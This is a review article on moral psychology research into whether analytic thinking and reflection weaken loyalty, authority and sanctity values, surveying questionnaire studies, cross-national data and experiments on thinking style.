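# Whether Reflection Weakens Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity Values

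## Binding values, reflection and the claim that one weakens the other

Binding values are moral concerns that tie people to groups, roles and sacred things. Psychologists usually count three, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and contrast them with the individualizing values of care and fairness, which centre on what happens to particular people. Educated, secular and analytically minded people tend to give binding values less weight than others do, but their concern for care and fairness is mostly as strong. A common explanation is that reflection weakens binding values because people ask themselves why obedience or chastity should matter, find few reasons, and come to care less about it. "Weakening" here means only that people endorse these values less, whether that is progress or a loss.

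The reading also matters for philosophers who would settle what people ought to value through an idealization procedure, which starts from people's present values and asks what they would value with more knowledge, better reasoning and more time. If reflection weakens some values and leaves others alone, the results of such a procedure will favor the others.

### Five foundations in two groups

The vocabulary comes from moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph set out in 2004. They had searched evolutionary psychology, cultural psychology and anthropology for concerns on which many societies build their moralities, and settled on five candidate foundations. Haidt recalls telling local Democrats in Charlottesville, after John Kerry lost the 2004 presidential election, that Democrats argued almost entirely from care and fairness while social conservatives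 drew on all five foundations. The next year he began work on a questionnaire with Jesse Graham and Brian Nosek.

| Foundation | Group | What it concerns | An everyday breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Individualizing | Emotional or physical harm to another person | A boy mocks a classmate's stammer |
| Fairness | Individualizing | Equal treatment, and reward in proportion to contribution | A flatmate runs the heating all winter and won't pay his share |
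| Loyalty | Binding | Standing by one's own group | A player passes his club's tactics to its rivals |
| Authority | Binding | Deference to legitimate superiors and to tradition | A teenager tells her grandfather to shut up at dinner |
| Sanctity (often "purity") | Binding | Contamination and degradation, bodily or spiritual | A mourner eats a takeaway off the coffin lid |

*The Moral Foundations of Desired Cultural Tightness* (Di Santo, Gelfand and colleagues, 2022) reports a positive correlation of .29 between binding and individualizing scores among 332 Italian university students. The two groups of values are therefore not opposite ends of one scale, and weaker loyalty does not in itself make someone kinder.

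Haidt also holds that moral judgments of every kind begin as fast, automatic intuitions. If reflection weakened intuitions in general, it should weaken care and fairness too, so anyone who claims that it weakens only the binding values needs to explain why.

### How psychologists measure these values

Most of the evidence comes from one instrument, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), which Graham, Nosek and colleagues (2011) presented in *Mapping the Moral Domain*. In the first half, respondents rate from 0 to 5 how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, such as whether someone suffered emotionally or showed a lack of respect for authority. In the second half, they rate from 0 to 5 how much they agree with statements such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue." Each half has three items per foundation, so scores for each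 foundation run from 0 to 30. According to the 2008 form of the MFQ by Graham, Haidt and Nosek, politically moderate Americans average 20.2 on care, 20.5 on fairness, 16.0 on loyalty, 16.5 on authority and 12.6 on sanctity.

Atari, Haidt and colleagues published a revised version, the MFQ-2, in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023). They cut 116 candidate statements to 36, testing them in countries including India, Iran, Ecuador and China. They dropped the relevance ratings, which had made the scales less consistent. They also split fairness into equality, which covers equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality, which covers reward according to merit or contribution. Across 19 nations the two correlated at only .21 on average, so a person's score on one only weakly predicts their score on the other.

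Moral vignettes are the main alternative. Respondents read a short scenario in which somebody violates one foundation, then judge the act itself. The scenarios are similar in sentence structure and complexity, and they avoid naming particular social groups because doing so could affect the results. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* compared versions with liberal targets, conservative targets and the original wording, and concluded that the link between a person's ideology and the values they endorse depends on the target.

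### What the scales may miss

Sanctity scores partly measure religion. One of the six sanctity items on the original questionnaire asks whether someone acted in a way that God would approve of. A believer who loses her faith and changes that answer from 5 to 0 drops five points out of thirty, even if her other opinions stay the same. That is a large fall, since the average moderate scores 12.6. Atari and colleagues removed the item because it served as a proxy for religious identity, but their replacement scale still correlated at .72 with religiosity in a mostly American sample. The new scale is also narrower than its name suggests. The statements most closely tied to its common factor praise chastity and virginity before marriage, while those about swearing, natural medicines and the body as a temple are only weakly tied to it. A low sanctity score may therefore reflect little more than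 relaxed views about sex.

The division into two groups has its own problems, which concern the kind of society psychologists have mostly studied. In *Liberals are WEIRDer than Conservatives*, Talhelm cites a review of psychological studies across cultures, which concluded that people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries are consistent outliers compared with the other 85 percent of the world's population. Societies can be more or less WEIRD. One index rates a society's cultural distance from the United States on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, with New Zealand at .053 and Egypt at .234.

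Atari and colleagues mapped which values go together in American data. In the answers of some 262,000 people to the original questionnaire, care and fairness formed a cluster almost separate from loyalty, authority and sanctity. In a sample of 515 Americans who took the MFQ-2, care and equality stayed together, but proportionality joined the binding values. When the same analysis was run in 19 other nations, 16 showed a single cluster. Ireland and New Zealand reproduced the American pattern, and in Peru equality paired with sanctity. So "binding values" may be a natural grouping in the United States but a convenient average in much of the rest of the world, and whether fairness withstands reflection may depend on whether a researcher measures equality or proportionality.

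The statistical case for the grouping is weak even in some Western samples. Kosic, Theodorou and Leone (2025), in *Do Binding Moral Foundations Predict a Hypothetical Moral Behavior?*, tested both the five-part and the two-part structure on 184 Italians, using only the agreement items. On an index where 1 is a perfect fit and researchers usually look for at least .90, the five-part model reached .72 and the two-part model .69. They kept the two groups for simplicity and defended the binding values against critics who doubt that they are moral values. *Remapping the foundations of morality* also reports that existing models of the questionnaire fit poorly. Researchers still commonly average the three scales into one binding score, which can hide a drop in sanctity when loyalty stays the same.

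Much of the early data also came from volunteers. The large American sample came from YourMorals.org, a website that attracts people interested in the subject. Young (2021), in *Do liberals and conservatives really have different moral foundations?*, summarizes a meta-analysis of 89 samples in which links between politics and moral foundations were about twice as large in the website's data as in independent samples. Among Black Americans in representative surveys, conservatism was only very weakly linked with authority and sanctity. Castilla-Estévez (2026), in *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA*, pooled 46 studies and also found the political differences, though they were weaker in traditional, group-oriented cultures. Correlations from a self-selected American sample, including those with education or thinking style, are therefore a poor guide to people in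 general.

Ordinary measurement error could even produce a little false selectivity. In one sample of 840 Americans and Indians, the original care and fairness scales had reliabilities of .66 and .64, against .86 for sanctity. Random error shrinks correlations. Leaving aside error in the other measure, the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the scale's reliability:

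observed *r* = true *r* × √reliability

If analytic thinking had a true correlation of −.20 with both fairness and sanctity, a researcher would observe −.16 for fairness and about −.19 for sanctity. This distortion is small and could not make two equal effects look like a clear decrease in one value and no change in the other.

Self-report is the hardest of these problems to avoid. Relevance ratings record people's explicit theories about what matters morally. A reflective person may rate disgust as irrelevant because she has decided it ought to be, and still condemn the mourner with the takeaway. The agreement items were meant to bring answers closer to concrete judgments, but *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self* objects that they too are rather general. Vignettes do better because respondents judge a particular act, though they might say or do something different if they encountered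 it.

### Reflection and the bat-and-ball problem

Reflection is the act of deliberately examining one's own judgments, including looking for reasons and inconsistencies. Analytic cognitive style is a trait, the ability and willingness to check a first intuitive answer and override it if it is wrong. Surveys mostly measure the trait, often with the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which Shane Frederick published in 2005. The original test has three short problems, each with a tempting wrong answer.

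In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people immediately think of ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. If the ball costs *b*, the bat costs *b* + 1.00, so 2*b* + 1.00 = 1.10 and the ball costs five cents. Because the algebra is easy and a quick check reveals the error, psychologists treat the wrong answer as a sign that someone went with the first thing that came to mind.

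The score also depends on arithmetic skill and on whether the respondent has seen the puzzle before. A larger problem is that the test doesn't measure whether people have reflected on their moral values. A person can get all three problems right without ever having considered why she would lie to protect her brother, and a canon lawyer who has argued about obedience for forty years may still answer ten cents to the bat-and-ball problem. A correlation between CRT scores and sanctity therefore concerns people who are good at checking their answers, whether or not they have ever examined their views on sanctity.

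### Four claims that can come apart

People who say that reflection weakens binding values usually mean at least four different claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

1. The weakening is selective: binding values fall while care and fairness hold.
2. Reflection causes it.
3. It works by revealing good reasons.
4. The resulting values are better.

Selectivity is the most tractable, because surveys can test it. They need to measure all the foundations in the same people, report loyalty, authority and sanctity separately, and compare the size of the changes directly. A significant drop in sanctity beside a non-significant drop in care does not establish that the two differ. The cross-national figures from Atari and colleagues show how untidy the result can be. People in societies culturally further from the United States scored higher on nearly everything, and the correlation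 with distance was .43 for sanctity and .25 for loyalty. For authority it was .15, about the same as the .16 for care. On those numbers sanctity stands out, loyalty somewhat, and authority hardly at all. (Even the sanctity figure needs care, since too many of the scale's items behaved differently from country to country for a safe comparison of national averages.)

A survey taken at a single time cannot establish that reflection weakens binding values. A student from a devout family might do well on the CRT, go to a secular university, make friends who don't care about chastity, and stop caring about it herself within two years. She would add to the correlation between analytic thinking and weak sanctity values even if she never thought the question through. Experiments that randomly assign some people to deliberate can test causation directly, provided the manipulation changes how people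 think and the effect outlasts the session. Studies that follow the same people over years can help show which change came first, but they leave more room for other causes.

Even if such experiments did show an effect, the claim about good reasons would still be open, because deliberation can change a judgment without improving the reasons for it. People who cannot put a conviction into words may drop it out of embarrassment, or because the arguments they happen to know favor the other side. Useful evidence would show whether strong arguments change people's minds more than weak ones, whether the change survives a good reply, and whether equally hard questioning would also weaken their commitment to care and fairness. If it would, care and fairness may hold up in ordinary life because people are rarely asked to justify them.

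Whether the result is better is an ethical question that experiments alone cannot answer. Facts matter, such as what happens to families or minorities when loyalty or sanctity weakens, but someone has to argue for a standard by which to judge them. The claim about reasons does not settle the question either. A society might give up a taboo for sound reasons and lose something no one realized the taboo was protecting, or it might simply forget a cruel taboo and be better off.

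## Do people who think more analytically hold these values less?

In American samples, people who think more analytically hold these values modestly less. The usual explanation comes from dual-process theories of reasoning, which distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Suppose a man reads about a woman who cuts up an old flag and cleans her bathroom with it. He feels at once that she did something wrong. If he has an analytic cognitive style, he treats that feeling as provisional and looks for a reason he would accept, such as an injury or a broken promise. If he finds none, he overrides the feeling and decides that the act was odd but permissible. If she had stolen the flag, he would have found that she wronged its owner and kept his original judgment.

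This account predicts selective weakening only because of what the man counts as an acceptable ground. A veteran who believes that citizens owe their flag respect can check his reaction just as carefully and conclude that it is justified. The account therefore works only if reflective people mostly accept harm and unfairness as grounds and mostly reject disloyalty, disobedience and degradation, and tests of thinking style do not measure which grounds people accept.

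### Correlations in American samples

Royzman, Landy and Goodwin (2014), in *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?*, studied which acts people moralize, meaning that they treat them as wrong whatever the local norms are. They compared acts that harm other people, such as fraud and theft, with acts that do not, such as wearing pajamas to work or consensual sex between adult siblings. Reynolds, Makhanova and colleagues (2020), in *Bound Together for God and Country*, summarize the result: people moralized stealing and forgery whatever their CRT scores, but only low scorers moralized incest. Royzman and colleagues concluded that reflection may influence which acts people see as moral matters, as well as how severely they condemn them. Incest tests only sanctity, though, so the finding is limited evidence about binding values in general.

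In the same year, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues asked 505 American online workers how important ten principles were to their moral thinking. Six were individualizing (such as being fair) and four were binding (such as patriotism and respect for legitimate authority). When Reynolds and colleagues reanalysed these data, higher CRT scores predicted weaker binding values (−.22) but were almost unrelated to individualizing values (−.01).

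Reynolds and colleagues also collected three samples of their own. In the first, 139 online workers took the CRT and the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire. CRT scores predicted binding values at −.32 and individualizing values at a non-significant .11. Participants in the second sample said how much money it would take for them to secretly stick a pin into a child's hand, curse their parents face to face, or accept a blood transfusion from a child molester. Answers ranged from no money to "never for any amount." The third sample consisted of students at a university in the American South, 80 percent of them Christian. Landy (2016), in *Representations of moral violations*, gave another online sample the original questionnaire, the CRT, and three logic problems in which the valid answer conflicts with what people already believe.

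| Sample | People | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reynolds and colleagues, online | 139 | .03 | .19 | −.19 | −.32 | −.31 |
| Reynolds and colleagues, online, payment scale | 151 | −.15 | −.11 | −.20 | −.17 | −.30 |
| Reynolds and colleagues, students | 183 | −.11 | .01 | −.18 | −.31 | −.12 |
| Landy, online | 226 | −.06 | .01 | −.17 | −.14 | −.23 |
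| Average, weighted by sample size | 699 | −.07 | .02 | −.18 | −.23 | −.23 |

The average correlations fit the claim of selectivity fairly well, but they are small. A correlation of −.23 means analytic thinking accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in sanctity scores. The binding value with the strongest negative correlation also varies by sample. Among the students it was authority, and the correlation with sanctity was not significant.

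The published correlations for the two groups of values differ clearly among the 139 online workers (p < .001) and less clearly among the students (p = .03). The difference on the payment scale is borderline (p = .06). These p-values come from a standard test for two correlations that share a variable.

The pattern also appears when people judge what others do rather than report their own principles. Landy had the same respondents judge 25 short descriptions of behavior. Pretests had matched the violations of each foundation for wrongness, at about 5 on a 9-point scale, so respondents had as much room to disagree about cruelty as about degradation. Analytic thinkers condemned the sanctity violations less (−.32) and the care violations about as much as anyone else (−.02). The figures were nearly the same in a later sample of 252 (−.34 and −.07).

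That later sample also produced a result that fits selectivity less well. Landy described a country whose people had all agreed long ago that a given act was fine, and asked whether it would still be wrong for someone raised there. Analytic thinkers were less inclined to call it wrong for every kind of violation. The correlation was −.38 for sanctity, but it was also −.22 for fairness and −.16 for care, both significant. They were apparently readier to let local consensus excuse anything, including cruelty. (In his first study, which used a yes-or-no version of the question, the correlations for care and fairness were too small to count.)

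### Overriding a feeling or having less of it

Analytic people might hold weaker sanctity values because they have weaker feelings of wrongness to begin with, rather than because they override those feelings through reflection.

In *Individual Differences in Reliance on Intuition Predict Harsher Moral Judgments*, Ward and King found that people with more faith in intuition, meaning how much they say they trust and follow their gut feelings, judged strange acts of doubtful harm more harshly. One possible explanation is that intuitive people skip a check that others carry out. If so, they should have answered faster. In the first sample, of 319 people, faith in intuition was unrelated to the time spent on these acts, although the software recorded only the total time on each page.

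In their third sample, of 312 people, CRT scores correlated at −.40 with disgust sensitivity, which the questionnaire measured with items such as hearing someone clear a throat full of mucus. A person can be untroubled by that without overriding a moral judgment. CRT scores also correlated at −.32 with sanctity, and the published correlations imply that this link shrinks to about −.16 when disgust sensitivity is held constant. Analytic people may have reasoned their way out of some of their disgust, but a difference in temperament would produce the same correlations.

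Research on other kinds of judgment also counts against the override step. *Why Does the Cognitive Reflection Test (Sometimes) Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* reports evidence that people who differ on these tasks do not differ in their disposition to overcome a first intuition. Any differences in their intuition and reflection may be present from the start. Thompson (2018) describes a problem with the timing. When a reasoning problem sets logic against belief, people are sensitive to the conflict even if they give the answer that fits their beliefs. Logical responses must therefore arise early enough to interfere, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that slow thinking corrects a fast default afterwards.

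People may also disagree about the facts. In the sample of 312, people with higher CRT scores tended to think the strange acts were less harmful (r = −.36). In the case of a woman who cleans with an old flag, the possible victims respondents could choose from included veterans, her country and the flag itself. Someone who believes the act hurts veterans has a harm-based reason for her judgment, so the check will not remove it.

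Faith in intuition also fails to separate the two groups of values clearly. In Ward and King's second sample (218 people), it correlated at .28 with loyalty, .27 with sanctity, .25 with authority and .24 with care, but only .08 with fairness. The care result does not contradict the table, because trusting intuition is not simply the opposite of doing well on the CRT (the two correlated at −.26). But it suggests that concern for suffering rests on intuition about as much as respect for authority does.

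### Intelligence and the "morality suppression" hypothesis

If Haidt is right that all moral judgments begin as intuitions, and people with higher cognitive ability are better at setting intuitions aside, every foundation should be weaker in them. Zakharin and Bates (2025), in *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults*, found support for this "morality suppression" hypothesis in two British studies with 1,320 participants in total. Dolan (2025) describes the procedure in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds*. In the first study, 463 people completed the MFQ-2 and, about two weeks later, tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning. In the second, preregistered study, 857 people did everything in one session. The researchers compared the suppression hypothesis with three alternatives: that intelligence has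 no link with the foundations, that it strengthens all of them, and that it favors individualizing values over binding ones.

According to the paper's abstract, higher general intelligence predicted weaker binding values (−.24 in the first study and −.25 in the second) and, only slightly less strongly, weaker individualizing values (−.19 and −.18). People with higher general intelligence tended to score lower on care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Higher verbal ability was also separately linked to lower sanctity.

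Part of the conflict with the American results is statistical. Zakharin and Bates used structural models, which correct for measurement error and so give larger estimates than raw scores. If both measures had reliabilities of about .75, −.19 would correspond to a raw correlation of about −.14, which studies of 139 or 183 people would often fail to detect. Pennycook's study, with 505 people, would probably detect an effect of that size, but its estimate for individualizing values was −.01, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −.10 to .08.

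The results might also differ because of how thinking was measured. Reynolds and colleagues stress that the CRT captures willingness to think analytically as well as ability, so perhaps ability weakens all moral intuitions and willingness weakens only the binding ones. But *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* (Hedrih, 2024) reports a selective pattern for intelligence. In an Australian sample of over 15,000 adults, more intelligent people gave more weight to benevolence and universalism and less to tradition, security and conformity. That study used a different list of values, which suggests that the results differ because of the scale used to measure values.

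The scale could plausibly matter because people score high on the MFQ-2 by endorsing statements, and some people endorse statements freely whatever they are about. If less able respondents do this more, intelligence will correlate negatively with every foundation, even where moral conviction is the same. Researchers who use lists of personal values often score each value relative to the person's average answer, which removes that tendency. This scoring also turns a fall in every value into a mixture of rises and falls, so the British and Australian findings could reflect the same underlying pattern. The MFQ-2's split of fairness may also contribute, but it cannot explain why care fell too. The scale therefore looks like a better explanation than the measure of thinking, but researchers would have to give both questionnaires and both kinds of test to the same people to settle the question.

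### Thirty societies

All the evidence above comes from three rich, English-speaking countries. *The link between intuitive thinking and social conservatism* (Yilmaz and Alper, 2019) used data on 7,263 people in 30 societies from Many Labs 2, an international replication project. Respondents solved three CRT-style puzzles and answered a short version of the original questionnaire. The project had scored each country on how WEIRD it is, and India scored lowest and Switzerland highest.

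In the countries above the average WEIRD score, each additional puzzle a person solved was associated with a binding score .136 points lower on a six-point scale. Someone who solved all three would score about .4 points below someone who solved none. In the remaining countries the figure was .006, with a confidence interval from −.036 to .048, so there was effectively no relationship.

The strength of the evidence for this contrast depends on the method. In the main analysis, which supports conclusions only about these 30 countries, WEIRDness made a highly significant difference. A method that supports conclusions about countries in general gave p = .036, and a further variant gave p = .053. Yilmaz and Alper also warn that translation problems or unfamiliarity with surveys could have added noise outside the WEIRD countries. Noise probably doesn't fully explain the contrast, though, because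 in those same countries people who solved more puzzles scored significantly higher on care and fairness (.052 per puzzle). In the WEIRD countries, people who solved more puzzles scored slightly lower (−.032).

Yilmaz and Alper also subtracted each person's individualizing score (care and fairness) from their binding score (loyalty, authority and sanctity). By this measure, analytic thinkers leaned more towards care and fairness in both groups of countries, by .104 points per puzzle in the WEIRD countries and .054 elsewhere. In the WEIRD countries, this was mostly because they had lower binding scores. Elsewhere, it was because they had higher care and fairness scores, while their binding scores were no different.

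This is a problem for the view that reflection exposes binding values as groundless wherever people engage in it, because that view predicts that people who think more analytically in India, China and Turkey should also hold these values less firmly. A defender could reply that reflection weakens a value only when people have some reason to question it, such as neighbors who get on well without it or familiar arguments against it. Yilmaz and Alper favor a political explanation, that thinking style matters more where left and right are clearly divided. In Turkey, supporters of the main social democratic party valued loyalty, authority and sanctity about as much as supporters of the two main conservative parties did, which leaves little variation for thinking style to predict. Either explanation limits the claim to certain kinds of society, leaving no support for the universal claim that reflection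 weakens these values on its own.

### Why mediation models cannot settle the order

Even in the United States, the correlations do not establish which comes first. Reynolds and colleagues proposed that people low in analytic thinking endorse binding values, which in turn lead them to religion and conservatism. They tested this with mediation models, which split the link between two variables into a part that runs through a third and a part that does not:

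indirect effect = *a* × *b*

In the first sample, the link from CRT scores to binding values was −.32, and the link from binding values to belief in God among people with the same CRT score was .40. Multiplying these gives an indirect effect of −.13, about half of the total correlation of −.25 between CRT scores and belief.

The causal order could also be reversed, with analytic thinking weakening belief in God and weaker belief then weakening binding values. The same sample's correlations give −.25 for the first link and about .39 for the second, so the indirect effect is about −.10. Both models reproduce the three correlations exactly, so no statistical test on these data alone can distinguish between them. Reynolds and colleagues accept that moral values may be a product of religious and political attitudes. Some of the overlap between belief in God and binding values also arises because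 the sanctity scale includes an item about God.

A third factor could influence both thinking style and values. Reynolds and colleagues themselves point to tight-knit communities, where everyone knows everyone and questioning a shared assumption can disturb a person's whole social network. A child who grows up in one may learn both to trust common opinion and to respect her elders, without either causing the other. Controlling for a few background variables does little to rule this out. Among Ward and King's 312 respondents, holding education constant reduces the correlation between CRT scores and sanctity only from −.32 to about −.30, but a six-step scale of qualifications is a poor measure of whom people met while earning them. That omission may matter a good deal. *Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which the link between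 childhood intelligence and socially progressive attitudes in adulthood depended heavily on whether people had gone to college.

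## Experiments that make people think harder or faster

If reflection weakens the binding values (loyalty, authority and sanctity), people randomly assigned to think harder should score lower on them than a control group, and people assigned to answer while distracted or hurried should score higher. Scores on care and fairness should barely change. Because assignment is random, upbringing and schooling should not differ systematically between the groups. Without a control group, researchers could not tell whether a gap between hurried and careful people came from the hurrying or the careful thinking.

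Psychologists began these experiments by asking whether mental effort explains why conservatives score higher than liberals on binding values. It could do so in two ways. Liberals might feel the pull of loyalty and sanctity as strongly as conservatives do, then override it, for example by deciding that cleaning with a flag is permissible. Or everyone might start from care and fairness, and conservatives might use effort to build up the binding values, which help them defend the existing order. Distraction should make liberals answer more like conservatives if the first account is right, and conservatives answer more like liberals if the second is.

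### Distracting and hurrying people

In *The role of cognitive resources in determining our moral intuitions*, Wright and Baril (2011) tested the two accounts with tasks that occupied people's attention or drained their self-control. Under these conditions, conservatives gave binding values less weight, which made them more like liberals, but liberals did not become more like conservatives. If reflection weakens binding values, conservatives who were less able to reflect should have given those values more weight, not less.

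The result is doubtful, however, because two later attempts to replicate it failed, as Yilmaz and Saribay (2017) report in *Activating analytic thinking enhances the value given to individualizing moral foundations*. They also describe an experiment on cognitive load, in which people answer questions while doing a second mental task. Participants under load valued care and authority more, and their other scores did not change significantly.

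Yilmaz and Saribay suspect that increases in binding scores under load are partly an artifact. Rejecting a statement takes more effort than accepting it, so distracted people may agree more and score higher on every foundation. This bias cannot explain why the conservatives in Wright and Baril's study scored lower. But it makes a rise in binding scores weak evidence unless care and fairness scores stay the same.

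The researchers who ran the load experiment also told people to answer without much thought, and those people endorsed hierarchy more and equality less. A general readiness to agree would have raised endorsement of both, so this result is harder to explain that way. It supports the prediction for authority, at least for the part that concerns rank, but the experiment did not test loyalty or sanctity.

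Yılmaz, İşler and Doğruyol (2021), in *Are We at All Liberal at Heart?*, ran a much larger test, with 3,275 people in two preregistered experiments that used time pressure to make people answer intuitively. In the first experiment, time pressure had no detectable effect on questionnaire scores. People might have seen similar survey statements before and been recalling settled opinions, so the researchers added new moral vignettes in the second experiment. Time pressure had no detectable effect on responses to either the questionnaire or the vignettes. They combined the two experiments in a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit an effect and no effect, and found strong evidence against an effect.

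Questionnaire answers may not be unusually fixed, though the worry about settled opinions was reasonable. Rehren (2020) found that, on three different measures, people's answers to the questionnaire were about as stable over time as their judgments about dilemmas in which someone must sacrifice one person to save others.

Besides reducing reflection, time pressure may push people towards socially approved answers. *Rushing towards virtue* reports an experiment in which 1,500 Americans completed a social desirability scale, which measures how far people present themselves in a flattering light. Those who had to answer quickly gave more flattering answers. If hurried people say what their own circle approves of, liberals might play down sanctity and conservatives might play it up, and the two shifts could cancel out in the average. This is speculative, but it is a reason to look at hurried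 liberals and conservatives separately.

### Prompting people to think harder

*Abstract thinking increases focus on harm and fairness* (Dolan, 2014) describes an experiment by the psychologists Jaime Napier and Jamie Luguri that produced the predicted pattern. Participants did a task designed to make them think either abstractly, about the big picture, or concretely, and then filled in a short version of the questionnaire. The abstract group gave more weight to individualizing values and less to binding values than the concrete group. The difference was about the same for liberals and conservatives.

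Yilmaz and Saribay point out that the experiment had no neutral group, so concrete thinking might have strengthened binding values while abstract thinking did nothing. They also doubt that abstract thinking is the same as effortful thinking. For example, a nurse deciding whether to report a particular colleague is thinking concretely but may be thinking much harder than someone thinking about justice in general.

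Their own two experiments, in Turkey, did include control groups. The researchers expected analytic thinking to raise individualizing scores and lower binding scores. In the first experiment, 396 adults completed the questionnaire and the three CRT problems, and about half did the problems first, to make them think more analytically. In the second, 103 university students tried the CRT problems and three problems about base rates. One base-rate problem described Jack, an introvert who enjoys writing computer programs and belongs to a group of 5 engineers and 995 lawyers. Most people guess that he is an engineer, though he is more likely to be a lawyer. Half of the students had a ten-minute training session that explained the correct answers, and the others worked on the problems without any explanation.

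| Experiment | Values | Control group | Analytic group | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRT problems first | Individualizing | 3.70 | 3.94 | 0.33 |
| CRT problems first | Binding | 3.29 | 3.31 | 0.02 |
| Ten-minute training | Individualizing | 4.46 | 4.78 | 0.51 |
| Ten-minute training | Binding | 3.13 | 3.19 | 0.08 |

Analytic thinking raised support for care and fairness as predicted, whatever people's politics, but binding values did not change, contrary to the prediction. A tendency to agree with statements cannot explain the rise, because people who think more carefully should be less prone to it. If the result is right, reflection could widen the gap between the two groups of values without weakening the binding ones. That would fit the correlations Yilmaz and Alper found outside WEIRD countries.

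The experiments were done in Turkey, which limits what we can conclude from them about Americans. In the control group of the first experiment, CRT scores were unrelated to every moral foundation. If Turkish adults who think more analytically don't already hold weaker binding values, there is no such link to explain. Repeating the training in the United States would be a better test.

Effortful thinking does not always favor care and fairness. *Market Mindset Reduces Endorsement of Individualizing Moral Foundations, but Not in Liberals* reports experiments on a mindset in which people attend to ratios and weigh rewards against costs. This mindset made the individualizing values, care and fairness, less important to participants, except liberals. Calculating prices and working out why an intuition is wrong both take effort, so the kind of thinking a task encourages may matter more than the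 amount.

### How much reflection these methods produce

If a method doesn't make people reflect, its failure to change their values doesn't show whether reflection would. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* (Isler and Yilmaz, 2022) compared the common methods in an online experiment with 3,667 British residents. Participants answered five reasoning problems, including the bat-and-ball problem, and their reflection score was the number they got right. The control groups averaged 2.24.

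| Method | What participants did | Change in reflection score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Long training | Learned about three common errors and summarized the lesson | +0.58 |
| Short training | Saw the correct answers without detailed explanations | +0.31 |
| Justification | Explained each answer in writing | +0.19 |
| Payment | Earned £0.20 for each correct answer | +0.18 |
| Delay | Waited at least 10 or 20 seconds before answering | About 0 |
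| Appeal to reason | Read that reason leads to good decisions and tried to rely on it | About 0 |
| Cognitive load | Memorized a pattern of dots before each problem | −0.19 to −0.23 |
| Time pressure | Tried to answer within 10 or 5 seconds | −0.38 to −0.46 |
| Appeal to emotion | Read that emotion leads to good decisions and tried to rely on it | −0.53 |

People who read the appeal to reason reported relying on reason more than the control groups did, by 0.93 standard deviations, but they solved no more problems. A researcher who only asked participants how they had been thinking would have concluded that the method worked. Time pressure lowered scores, but it also led people to give wrong answers other than the tempting ones, so part of its effect was confusion. Most people in the five-second group did not answer in time.

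An earlier experiment with 1,748 people gave similar results. It used puzzles that need less arithmetic, such as working out what place a runner is in after passing the person in second place. Training and written justification improved scores, but waiting did not, and neither did recalling a time when careful reasoning had led to a good result.

Even the methods that work may not make people reflect more on moral questions. Isler and Yilmaz acknowledge that their training may have done so well because the lesson and the test both consisted of reasoning problems. Someone who has just learned to distrust her first answer to the bat-and-ball problem may not think to question her initial judgment about chastity.

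The size of these changes also helps to show what a moral experiment could hope to detect. Among Pennycook's 505 American workers, CRT scores correlated with binding values at −.22. Suppose that this correlation is entirely causal, and that a temporary boost in reflection works like a lasting difference of the same size. Then, in standard deviations:

expected change in binding values = change in reflection × correlation

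The long training should lower binding values by 0.58 × 0.22, or about 0.13 standard deviations. Researchers would need roughly 1,900 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change that small. Yilmaz and Saribay had 396 in one experiment and 103 in the other, so their results are compatible with a modest weakening of binding values. Small experiments that find an effect also tend to overestimate its size, so the large rises in care and fairness may be overestimates.

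The time-pressure experiments are more informative. By the same calculation, a five-second limit should raise binding values by about 0.10 standard deviations. With 3,275 people in two equal groups, researchers would detect an effect of that size more than 80 percent of the time. If a ten-second limit had the weaker effect in the table, they would detect it about two-thirds of the time. They found no effect, which counts against the prediction, though they could have missed a smaller one.

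### Reasons and rules in moral dilemmas

Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski asked people to think about the reasons for their moral judgments, whereas most of these experiments had people practice reflection on something other than morality. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes their three experiments, which had 165, 249 and 503 participants. Everyone judged whether actions in 48 dilemmas were acceptable. In some dilemmas a moral norm such as "do not lie" counted against the action, and in others a norm such as "help those in need" counted in its favor. How much good and harm the actions did also varied. By comparing answers across the dilemmas, the researchers could separate a person's sensitivity to norms from sensitivity to consequences and from a general preference for acting or not acting.

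In all three experiments, people who thought about their reasons were more sensitive to norms than people who relied on their intuitions, but they were more sensitive to consequences in only one. A group in the third experiment that thought carefully about its intuitions showed no similar increase in sensitivity to norms. Differences in how long people took did not consistently explain the effect. The increase therefore seems to depend on looking for reasons, not just on extra effort.

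These findings count against the view that reflection generally makes people abandon moral rules in favor of calculating outcomes. They count less against the narrower claim that reflection weakens binding values, because the norms in the dilemmas mostly concerned causing or preventing harm. A person may easily find a reason not to lie to a friend and still struggle to find one for obeying a grandfather. Ng and colleagues did not control which reasons people thought about, so the experiments cannot show what kind of reasoning produced the change.

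Psychologists have done far more experiments on sacrificial dilemmas than on the binding values of loyalty, authority and sanctity. In the best-known dilemma, the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. The psychologist Joshua Greene argues that people tend to reject such sacrifices when they respond quickly and automatically, and to accept them when they reason more slowly. This resembles the claim that reflection weakens binding values, since in both cases reflection is supposed to overrule an intuition that has little to do with minimizing harm.

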